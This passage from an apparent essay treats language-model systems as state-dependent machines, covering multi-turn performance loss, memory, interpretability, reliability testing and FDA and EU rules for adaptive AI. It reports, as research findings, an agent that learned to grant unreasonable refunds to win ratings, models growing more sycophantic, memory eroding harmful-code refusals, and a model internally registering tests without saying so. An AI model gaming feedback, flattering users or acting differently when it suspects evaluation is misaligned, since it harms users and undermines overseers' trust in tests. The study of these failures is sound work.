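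Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it groups its additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks. When Horace He switched to routines that group the additions in the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

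The other users' requests affect the output only while the server is processing them, so this variation does not depend on history. The requests act as an extra input that the user cannot see. Like Ashby's pendulum, the model looks indeterminate to her because her record is incomplete.

### The conversation as state

A chat program gives the model the entire conversation each time the user sends a message. If x is her message, z the conversation so far and y the reply, the next state is

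z′ = z followed by x and y.

The same message can now get different replies, so the chat is a non-trivial machine. Its next-state function is unusually simple, because it only adds text to the end. The user can read the machine's state by scrolling up, except for any hidden instructions the company has added.

A researcher with direct access to a language model is better placed than Moore's experimenter. She can paste in any conversation, including one that never took place, and run as many copies of the model as she can pay for.

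Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much it matters whether a model gets an instruction all at once or in pieces over a conversation. They split up 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing a Python function or solving a word problem. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then adds the other facts, at most one per message. A model that answers before it is told about the melting might say three hours, and would then have to correct this to five.

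Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Every model did worse on every task when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages, by 39% on average. Splitting the instructions had not lost much information, since models given all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their score on the unsplit instructions.

For two of the models and four of the tasks, they also tried restating all the pieces at the end of the conversation. The average scores out of 100 were:

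| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time | One at a time, then all restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The second and last columns show history-dependence most clearly. In both cases the final message contains the whole task, but the scores are 14 to 18 points lower when a conversation precedes it. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose full answers too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier attempts.

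The models also became much less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times and compared scores near the top of the range with scores near the bottom. When the instruction came in pieces, the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points. The scores near the top fell by only 16%. Setting the temperature to zero helped little when the instruction came in pieces. GPT-4o's gap fell to 2.8 points with the instruction in one message, but was still around 30 points with the instruction in pieces, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero.

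The rounding errors that He describes are a likely explanation. Turing expected small errors not to grow in machines that move between clearly separate states. But in a language model, a tiny error can change one token, which, unlike the error itself, becomes part of the conversation that all later replies build on.

### Editing the model's past

A lower score in a long conversation could result from the user's messages, the model's replies or the amount of text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave the same kind of split instructions to five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, all at temperature zero. The models lost between 13.7 and 22.4 points out of 100. To separate the possible causes, they then rewrote the state. They replayed each conversation with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with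 the word "Acknowledged".

Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the final score by an average of 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calling other programs but fell by 13.3 on coding, where earlier drafts were presumably useful. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was almost the same, 6.8 points instead of 6.9, so it was not caused by the shorter text.

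Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure probably overstates the effect of individual replies, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and some of the improvements would have been luck. When they repeated 60 of the strongest effects twice, only 43 were in the same direction in all three runs. The average of 2.7 points is more reliable evidence, because they did not select the conversations behind it for having gone badly, and chance variation should cancel out.

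Similar losses appear outside these six tasks. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports on 542 programming tasks in which a user changed the requirements over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts. Letting the models look up documents improved their answers but did not remove the loss, and the best lookup method lost the most points.

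### Notes, files and tools

Starting a new chat used to reliably reset an assistant, but many assistants now keep notes about a user between conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one program extracts short notes from a conversation, another finds the relevant ones later, and a third inserts them into the text the model receives. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear to add a fixed set of such notes at the start of each conversation.

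The model itself is still a trivial machine, since the notes are part of its input. But the user may not see which notes the program has inserted. She is now in the position of Ashby's guest watching the dog, because an answer may depend on something she mentioned six months ago.

Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to measure how often models gave overly approving answers with and without this context. Profiles summarizing what a model had stored about the user had the largest effect, raising the rate of such answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more approving even when the added conversations were invented, so knowledge of the user cannot fully explain the increase.

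Memory has a larger role in *agents*, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, described an agent that learns from its work with the rule

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r),

where θ stands for the agent's model, memory, tools and working procedure, τ for what happened during the latest task, and r for the feedback. This is a next-state function under another name.

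In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of ordinary programming problems three times and stored a summary of the strategies it used. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summary added to its input, it refused 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The stored text affected its refusals, but the comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves or just the presence of more text about coding made the difference.

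Another experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent through 100 rounds, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much worse, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it began giving refunds to get good ratings. Each test was small, but the logs provide a plausible cause for the change.

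Tools extend a language model system's state beyond the text. If an agent deletes a file, the next command to open it will fail, whether or not anything in the conversation mentions the deletion. As with von Foerster's rat and maze, the agent's output becomes its environment's input, and the environment's output becomes the agent's. Shao and colleagues gave agents two similar jobs in a row, such as unpacking an ordinary archive and then one that might contain a malicious file path. A tool that an agent wrote for the first job remained available for the second. Averaged across eight models, agents handled the second job unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In many of these cases, the stored tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks.

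### Training changes the rules

A conversation does not change a language model's weights. If the model behaves differently at the end of a conversation, the difference comes from the longer text it is responding to, and it will behave as it did at the start if someone gives it the starting text again. Further training changes the weights, and therefore how the model responds to every text.

Training changes a language model's function from input to output, as in von Foerster's "finite function machine". If the model's state includes its weights, this also counts as a change of state, with the training program supplying the next-state function.

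The order of the training examples can change the resulting model. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards the example's value. Training on 4 and then 8 moves the weight to 2 and then to 5. Training on 8 and then 4 moves it to 4, where it stays. Large models have billions of weights and take much smaller steps, but each of their updates also depends on the weights that earlier updates produced.

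Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) report in *Fresh in memory* that a small language model retained traces of this order. They trained the model on six similar sets of facts, one after another. A simple statistical test of its internal activity could then distinguish facts learned early from those learned late with about 90% accuracy.

The mix of examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, describes how training on insecure code made models behave badly in areas unrelated to programming. Shao and colleagues studied models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems, and found that all of them gave more unsafe answers afterwards, even though no examples were deliberately harmful. When the researchers ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested the models every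 ten, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the refund agent. A further round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

### Communication without understanding

Sociologists who work with Luhmann's theory have studied such systems from the user's side. In *Artificial Communication?* (2017), Elena Esposito argued that algorithms became more effective when their designers stopped trying to reproduce human thought and tried to reproduce the ability to communicate. She applied this argument to ChatGPT in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, holding that such systems take part in communication without understanding it, by producing outputs from which people create their own information.

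The layers described above are compatible with her view. A chat can respond to everything a person has said so far because the program gives the model the whole conversation again. This procedure would be the same whether or not the model understood anything, so it cannot settle that question. Laban and Hayashi's results do qualify the claim that algorithms have learned to take part in communication. People often explain what they want a little at a time, and the tested models were much worse at handling this than at answering a complete request.

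In *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, the architect Dietmar Koering applies von Foerster's term to people, arguing that AI development needs ethical values so that humans do not turn into trivial machines. Classifying AI systems as trivial or non-trivial does not directly address this concern, since a person can use a trivial machine without becoming one. Jain and Park's results suggest a more specific worry. If an assistant increasingly agrees with its user, and she relies on it to check her opinions, the two could settle into a pattern in which neither corrects the other. Von Foerster would have called this pattern an eigen-behaviour. Jain and Park measured only the assistant's behaviour, so whether people's opinions become more fixed remains an open question.

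### What the weights do not tell their owners

Von Foerster granted that anyone who has a machine's table can easily work out what it will do. The developers of a language model have the equivalent of that table in the model's weights. With routines like He's, they can also repeat a run exactly. Yet their models regularly do things they did not expect. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes researchers who observed in 2021 that creators and users were still discovering capabilities of large models years after the models were trained.

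One reason is that developers do not build these models from known rules, whereas someone can build a pull-cord light that way. Developers choose the training program and the data, and the program then sets the weights, so they know how they made the machine but have not decided what it should do in each case.

Developers can find out what a model will do with a particular text by running it. But the most important questions, such as whether the model will ever explain how to make a certain poison, concern every text that anyone might enter. Running the model on a million texts answers the question only for those million. To answer it for all texts, developers would need a shortcut, like checking the last digit of a number to see whether it is even. Nobody knows of such a shortcut for most questions about a language model.

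Even when a mechanism is fully known, there may be no practical way to work backwards from its output to its input. Websites commonly store a scrambled version of each password instead of the password itself, and scramble each login attempt the same way to compare the two. A thief who steals the file and the scrambling program has the complete mechanism and can check any guess, but he cannot read the passwords from it.

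Neural networks can pose the same difficulty. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that, for a common type of network, deciding whether any input in a given range produces a given kind of output is NP-complete. No known method can do this efficiently for every such network, though a particular network may be much easier to check.

### Recovering a table from a network

Researchers have tried to replace a network's weights with a table that people can read. The most direct attempt dealt with *recurrent networks*, an older design that reads text one symbol at a time and stores information about it in a fixed-length list of numbers. This list is the network's internal state, which it updates with an explicit next-state function.

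In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used Angluin's L* algorithm to extract finite-state machines from recurrent neural networks. They used the network's output to answer the algorithm's membership queries. To check a machine that L* proposed, they divided the network's possible states into regions, treated each region as one state, and compared the resulting machine with the proposed one. Any disagreement meant either that the proposed machine was wrong, which gave L* a counterexample, or that the regions were too coarse, in which case they divided them further.

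The method exposed mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. A network trained to recognize simple email addresses had a perfect score on its test examples, yet the extraction found that it accepted some strings without an @ sign. These networks had learned small artificial languages, which a finite-state machine with few states can describe well, but a machine that small could not describe a model that writes essays and programs.

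Current language models have a different design, the *transformer*, which uses the whole preceding text at each step. Its internal activity need not correspond to a short list of states, even when the system it models can be described by one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen, Rambachan and colleagues (2024) tested for this correspondence by applying Moore's test for distinguishable states to transformers they had trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. If two routes lead to the same junction and the passengers have the same destination, the same continuations are possible from there. A model that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after both routes, and should distinguish between routes that lead to different junctions.

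The models nearly always gave legal next turns, but they often failed these tests. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the outputs included streets that do not exist, and the directions became much less reliable when the taxi had to make detours. In a later study of planetary orbits, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues found that a transformer could predict a planet's path well without having learned Newton's law of gravitation in a form it could apply to related tasks. These were small models with narrow training, so the largest systems may not fail in the same way. Still, the failures show that accurate predictions on familiar inputs are weak evidence about a model's internal states, just as the visitor's tests were weak evidence about the lamp's hidden counter.

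Li and colleagues also measured how replacing a single earlier reply changed the internal activity of one of the models they studied, the open Qwen3-14B. Replacements that improved the result changed the model's later activity slightly more than replacements that made no difference. But no internal measurement identified the influential replies across all three kinds of task they examined, so they still had to rerun the conversation to find out which replies mattered, even with access to all the model's weights.

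### Reading the state instead of the rules

*Interpretability* is AI research that tries to explain what happens inside such models. For years the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, aimed to understand a network's mechanisms completely by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that the team was giving priority to work that can improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the company needed to investigate cases where its models had misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

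Lindsey also gave a reason concerning the boundary of the machine. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can monitor that text. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. An observer can learn less from the conversation when a model does more of the work internally, even though only the conversation carries over from one message to the next.

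Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire doesn't think that complete understanding is out of reach. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that had discouraged them. Early studies found that single *neurons*, the small units that make up a network, responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames this mostly on flaws in older designs and weak tools. In an image network with ordinary improvements to its design, he could interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer, where he had earlier found almost none he could interpret. His working hypothesis is that most neurons can be interpreted in models with up to trillions of weights.

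If he is right, researchers will have a much better description of the parts, but they will still need to work out what the parts do together on untried inputs. Ashby was in the same position with his Grandfather Clock. Researchers also label each neuron based on the texts on which they have observed it, so a label may be wrong for an unusual text.

Other tools have the more limited aim of describing what is happening in a model during a particular run. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe in words a list of numbers from inside the original model, and a second copy to recover the numbers from that description. The more accurately the second copy recovers the numbers, the more information the description must contain. The description could still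 be false in its ordinary sense, because the two copies could give words private meanings, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its written output never mentioned one. Someone reading only the conversation could not have known this. Anthropic now uses tools that translate internal activity into text in some of its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

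## Testing and approving systems that change after release

If developers cannot tell from a model's weights what it will do, they and the authorities that approve their products have to test it.

### What a passed test shows

An operation can still be risky even if a surgeon has performed it 100 times without losing a patient. If every patient had a 3% chance of dying, all 100 would survive about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule for surgeons who report no complications. If n trials produce no failures, and n is more than 30, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

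The 3 in 3/n comes from the probability of passing every test. A system that fails with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This equals 0.05 when np is about 3. "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than one time in twenty. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

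According to the summary in O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the rule requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure. A non-trivial machine can violate both conditions, and even the surgeon's record may not meet the second, since surgeons get better with practice.

### A fault that needs a history

A customer-service assistant could answer the first 29 messages of every conversation correctly and every later message incorrectly, yet pass 10,000 tests that each send one message in a new chat. By the rule of three, those tests would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate on first messages is below 0.03%, but they wouldn't measure its failure rate later in a conversation.

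That is true of first messages, but a customer who sends 40 messages gets 11 wrong answers, a failure rate of 27.5%. A million more tests of the same kind would lower the tester's limit without revealing the fault, but a single conversation of 30 messages would reveal it.

Real products have had faults like this. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power if its generator control units had been on continuously for 248 days, because a counter in their software would overflow. (A counter that goes up a hundred times a second reaches 2³¹ after 248.6 days.) The agency ordered airlines to switch the power off and on again regularly, which reset the counter.

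The tester can correct her statistics by treating a whole conversation as one trial. If she holds 300 separate conversations of 40 messages and finds no failure, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such conversations contain one. This takes 12,000 messages, not many more than before. The result applies only to conversations of that length that resemble the ones customers have. One conversation of 12,000 messages would count as only one trial. If the assistant's first reply determined all its later behaviour, as the first press did on the box with a red and a green button, she would have tested only one of the possibilities.

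A trial of an assistant that keeps notes between chats has to cover a user's whole history with it, which may last months. The agent that granted unreasonable refunds began doing so only after 50 rounds of work. Moore proved that no finite test can rule out a fault that appears even later, unless the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states the system can have.

### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

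Some products have to be so reliable that testing cannot show they meet the requirement, even when their failure rate is constant. The best-known requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this isn't excessive. Even at that rate, a given system has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

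In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would have to run. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which on average runs for ten billion hours before it fails. The expected time until testers see one failure depends on how many copies they run at once:

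| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would also be too few for a reliable estimate.

The table is based on the assumption that ten copies running for a year are as informative as one copy running for ten years, which holds only if a copy's age makes no difference. Ten thousand generator control units running for a day each would total more than 27 years of operation, but none of them would get near day 248. Butler and Finelli noted the problem in a footnote. If the failure rate changes over time, testers have to measure it separately for each age of the system, which makes a task that is already intractable for a constant rate even harder.

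Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing six bugs from a program reduced its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once 23 bugs had been removed. But finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs so rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They added that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the program for a long time again seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair.

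They also worked out what an observer can expect after a period without failures. If she knows nothing else about the system and it has run for t₀ hours, the probability that it will run for at least another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has lasted 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. A tester who wanted an even chance of it lasting another billion hours would first have to watch it run for a billion hours.

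An observer usually knows something else, such as how the developers worked. But a good record for their method adds only limited confidence. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of its n previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight uses, that chance is 90%, which is too low for an airline.

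These results do not rule out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. People knew this only because many copies had been in use for a long time. There is also no single numerical limit on what testing can show for all systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could be tested in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini later complained, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that readers had credited them with fixed limits they had never set. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but that this made it more important to ask whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

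Testers of language models usually aim for a much less strict standard than one failure in a billion hours, which is easier to demonstrate statistically. Testing is still difficult because these systems have so many users. A service with 100 million conversations a day and a failure rate of one in a million conversations would fail 100 times a day, and its developers would need three million test conversations without a failure to support a claim that the rate is even that low.

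### Locked and adaptive medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many kinds of medical software before they go on sale. In 2019 it published *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper on software that keeps learning after release. The paper defined a *locked* algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. This is almost exactly von Foerster's definition of a trivial machine, and one of the FDA's examples is a look-up table. An *adaptive* algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may give different outputs before and after an update.

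Nearly all the AI software that the FDA had approved by then was locked. A manufacturer that wanted to change its software substantially had to apply again. The paper acknowledged that this procedure was not designed for software that adapts. It distinguished three kinds of change. A new version may detect breast lesions better, accept images from another maker's scanner, or serve a new purpose, such as giving a definitive diagnosis instead of only assisting a doctor.

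A system with fixed weights does not necessarily meet the definition of "locked". If a hospital assistant stores notes on each patient and consults them later, it changes with use and may answer the same question differently next month, even though its weights stay the same. A chat program changes in the same way within an hour. Rules that apply only when a manufacturer retrains its model would not cover either system.

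Even a locked program, which is a trivial machine, can become unsafe when its inputs change, for example because a hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat younger patients. The program then applies the same function to images unlike those its maker tested it on.

### Approving the changes in advance

The FDA handles planned changes to a product after release through the *predetermined change control plan*. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have, according to *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the August 2025 version of the FDA's final guidance. If the FDA accepts the plan together with the product, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress had already given these plans a legal basis in section 515C of the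 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The guidance covers automatic updates as well as those that people make by hand, according to StarFish Medical, a company that designs medical devices.

In terms of the 1970 definition, the FDA used to approve only an output function. With a change plan, it also approves part of a next-state function, since the plan determines which version may follow the current one. It does this by setting tests that any new version must pass, rather than listing the versions.

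It matters which earlier version those tests use for comparison. If a program finds 95% of tumours and its plan lets each new version find up to one percentage point fewer than the one before, ten updates could bring it down to 85% without breaking the plan. If every version must instead come within one point of the original, the program can never fall below 94%.

Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, reports that under the guidance a plan should contain a limited number of modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify each one. According to Healthcare Dive, the plan should also state whether the changes will be automatic and whether they will be the same at every hospital. A program that adapts separately to 500 hospitals may become 500 different programs, and testing one reveals little about the others.

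So far the plans have mostly been used to schedule ordinary updates. An FDA official said in late 2024 that the agency had not yet authorized any device that adapts continuously, Healthcare Dive reported. Guidance on what should happen after release is less advanced. The FDA published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025 and still planned to complete it in April 2026, according to MedTech Dive. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

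### The European rules in December 2026

Under the definition in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so systems that keep learning after release and systems with fixed weights both count. The strictest obligations apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants, mark examinations or serve as safety components in certain products.

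If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires its makers to deal with *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might learn from the performance of the people an employer hires. If it ranks graduates of one college too low, the employer will hire few of them, and the program will get little evidence that it was wrong. Its output returns as its input, as in von Foerster's closed machines, and the program may settle into repeating the same mistake.

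Makers of high-risk systems must assess them before sale and again after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system meets the requirements, or one that alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system that its maker determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This provision resembles the FDA's change plan. Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents.

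Most of these obligations were supposed to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), of 8 July 2026, postponed many of them, partly because the technical standards were late. It came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the postponed obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

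The tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in one group of regulated products. If so, their makers must already monitor how these systems behave, two years before they have to meet the requirements on feedback loops.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that are trained before approval and then frozen, which excludes those that learn in operation. For most purposes the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but under the European Union's amending law, aviation rules are expected to include corresponding requirements "in due course". The same law moved machinery into the group of products to which the Act mostly does not apply directly, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

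| Rule | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of locked software | freezes the system | usual practice |
| FDA change plans | bounds its changes | final guidance, latest version August 2025 |
| AI Act, feedback loops and planned changes | bounds its changes | applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, monitoring and incident reports | watches it | already applies to some products, according to Digital Policy Alert |
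| European aviation concept paper | freezes the system | guidance, not law |

None of the three approaches is enough alone. Freezing the weights doesn't stop the conversation, the notes or the outside world from changing, and limiting the changes works only as well as the tests in the plan. Monitoring finds a fault after it has done some harm, and rare faults can take a long time to appear. A fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each use has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000 uses.

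### Is it incoherent to certify a non-trivial machine?

A reader who accepts von Foerster's conclusions might object to all these procedures on the grounds that certifying a non-trivial machine is incoherent. Certifying a machine means promising that it will behave acceptably, and nobody has grounds to make that promise if nobody can work out from outside how the machine will behave.

The objection assumes that the promise covers everything the machine will do. Most certificates concern particular properties, and someone can prove a property without knowing the rest of the machine. A pump that gives a patient a fixed dose of painkiller can serve as an example. Every hour, a learning program decides whether to ask for a dose. Nobody knows how it decides, and it may change from day to day. A simple guard between the program and the pump counts the doses given in a row. Three in a row would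 be dangerous, so the guard refuses the third:

| Doses in a row so far | Program asks for none | Program asks for a dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none given, then 0 | dose given, then 1 |
| 1 | none given, then 0 | dose given, then 2 |
| 2 | none given, then 0 | dose refused, then 0 |
| 3 (unsafe) | none given, then 0 | dose refused, then 0 |

The guard starts at 0. After one hour it can be at 0 or 1, and after two hours at 0, 1 or 2. Every table cell for these three states leads back to one of the three, so the guard can never reach 3. This proof covers every sequence of requests, however long, and so every program that could produce one. An engineer needs to check only six cells, even if the program has 10¹⁰⁰ states or a fault that appears only after thirty years. If the guard allowed the third dose, the same procedure would find the danger in three steps.

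The proof does not show that the program gives doses when the patient needs them. A pump that never gave a dose would also satisfy the property, while leaving the patient in pain, so the engineer still has to test for this. Littlewood and Strigini added that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which the real product may not match. For example, a leaking valve could deliver a third dose that the guard never counted. The proof itself may also contain a mistake. Computers now check many proofs, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini regretted that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property of software turned out to be false.

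A monitor can enforce some properties without any proof about the machine. One example is "never three doses in a row". Any violation shows up in a finite record, and the monitor can block a dose that would follow two others. A monitor can't detect a violation of "the pump will respond to every request eventually", because a request that has gone unanswered for a year might still get an answer tomorrow, but it can check whether the pump responds within one minute. "The assistant never gives harmful advice" is also hard to monitor, because nobody has a rule that sorts all advice into harmful and harmless. The monitor is therefore often another language model, which also makes mistakes.

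It therefore makes sense to certify a non-trivial machine as long as the property, the assumptions and the evidence are specified in the certificate. But von Foerster's argument is a reason against certifying good behaviour in general after a finite number of tests.

### What tools can prove about a neural network

The guard is easy to verify because it has four states. Verifying a neural network directly means proving that every input in some range leads to an acceptable output. Many networks consist of neurons that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so each neuron is either on or off. Once every neuron's setting is fixed, the network does only simple arithmetic, which a tool can check exactly. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The tools therefore calculate the range of values each neuron can take, rule out settings that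 cannot occur, and split the rest into cases only where they have to.

Katz and colleagues, who proved NP-completeness for networks of this type, tested their method in 2017 on 45 small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 such neurons. In one test, they checked whether the network's score for "no conflict" would stay below a certain value whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower.

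Researchers have since tried verification tools on much larger networks. The benchmarks for the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The tools had to determine whether small changes to a given picture, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all of them, could make the network classify it differently. A proof that they could not applies only to small changes to that picture. A network's inclusion in the benchmarks also does not mean that the tools could answer every question about it.

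Qwen3-235B, the language model that gave 80 descriptions of Feynman, has about 1,700 times as many weights as VGG-16. Its size makes verification harder, and a verification tool also needs an exact definition of an acceptable output, which doesn't exist for most of what people want from a language model. Developers can more easily prove something about the software around the model. If an agent's computer account has no permission to delete files, a proof that the operating system enforces permissions covers any command the model writes, like the guard on the pump.

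### What predictability costs

Developers also make language models more predictable through *post-training*. A model that has only learned to continue internet text may answer a question with another question. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then on judgements of its own answers made by people or programs. This makes the model much more useful but also narrows the range of what it writes.

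In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu, Chong and colleagues measured the narrowing by comparing successive versions of an open model on creative writing. They scored each version by how much its answers to the same request differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the original model to 20.8% after training on example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. They attribute part of the loss to the people who judge the answers, who tend to prefer text that feels familiar.

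Different companies' models also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. A single answer can be good, so a person who asks one model for ideas may not notice the loss of variety, which becomes visible when thousands of people ask.

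On tasks with a right answer, narrowing can help or hurt, depending on the number of attempts. Imagine two problems and two versions of a model. The original solves each problem in 20% of attempts, while the trained version always solves one and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained version solves 50% on average and the original 20%. With 20 attempts, the trained version still solves only one problem, while the original has a 98.8% chance of solving each. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that the trained models they tested did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many. Their result concerns the models and training methods of that time, and longer or more varied training may not have the same effect.

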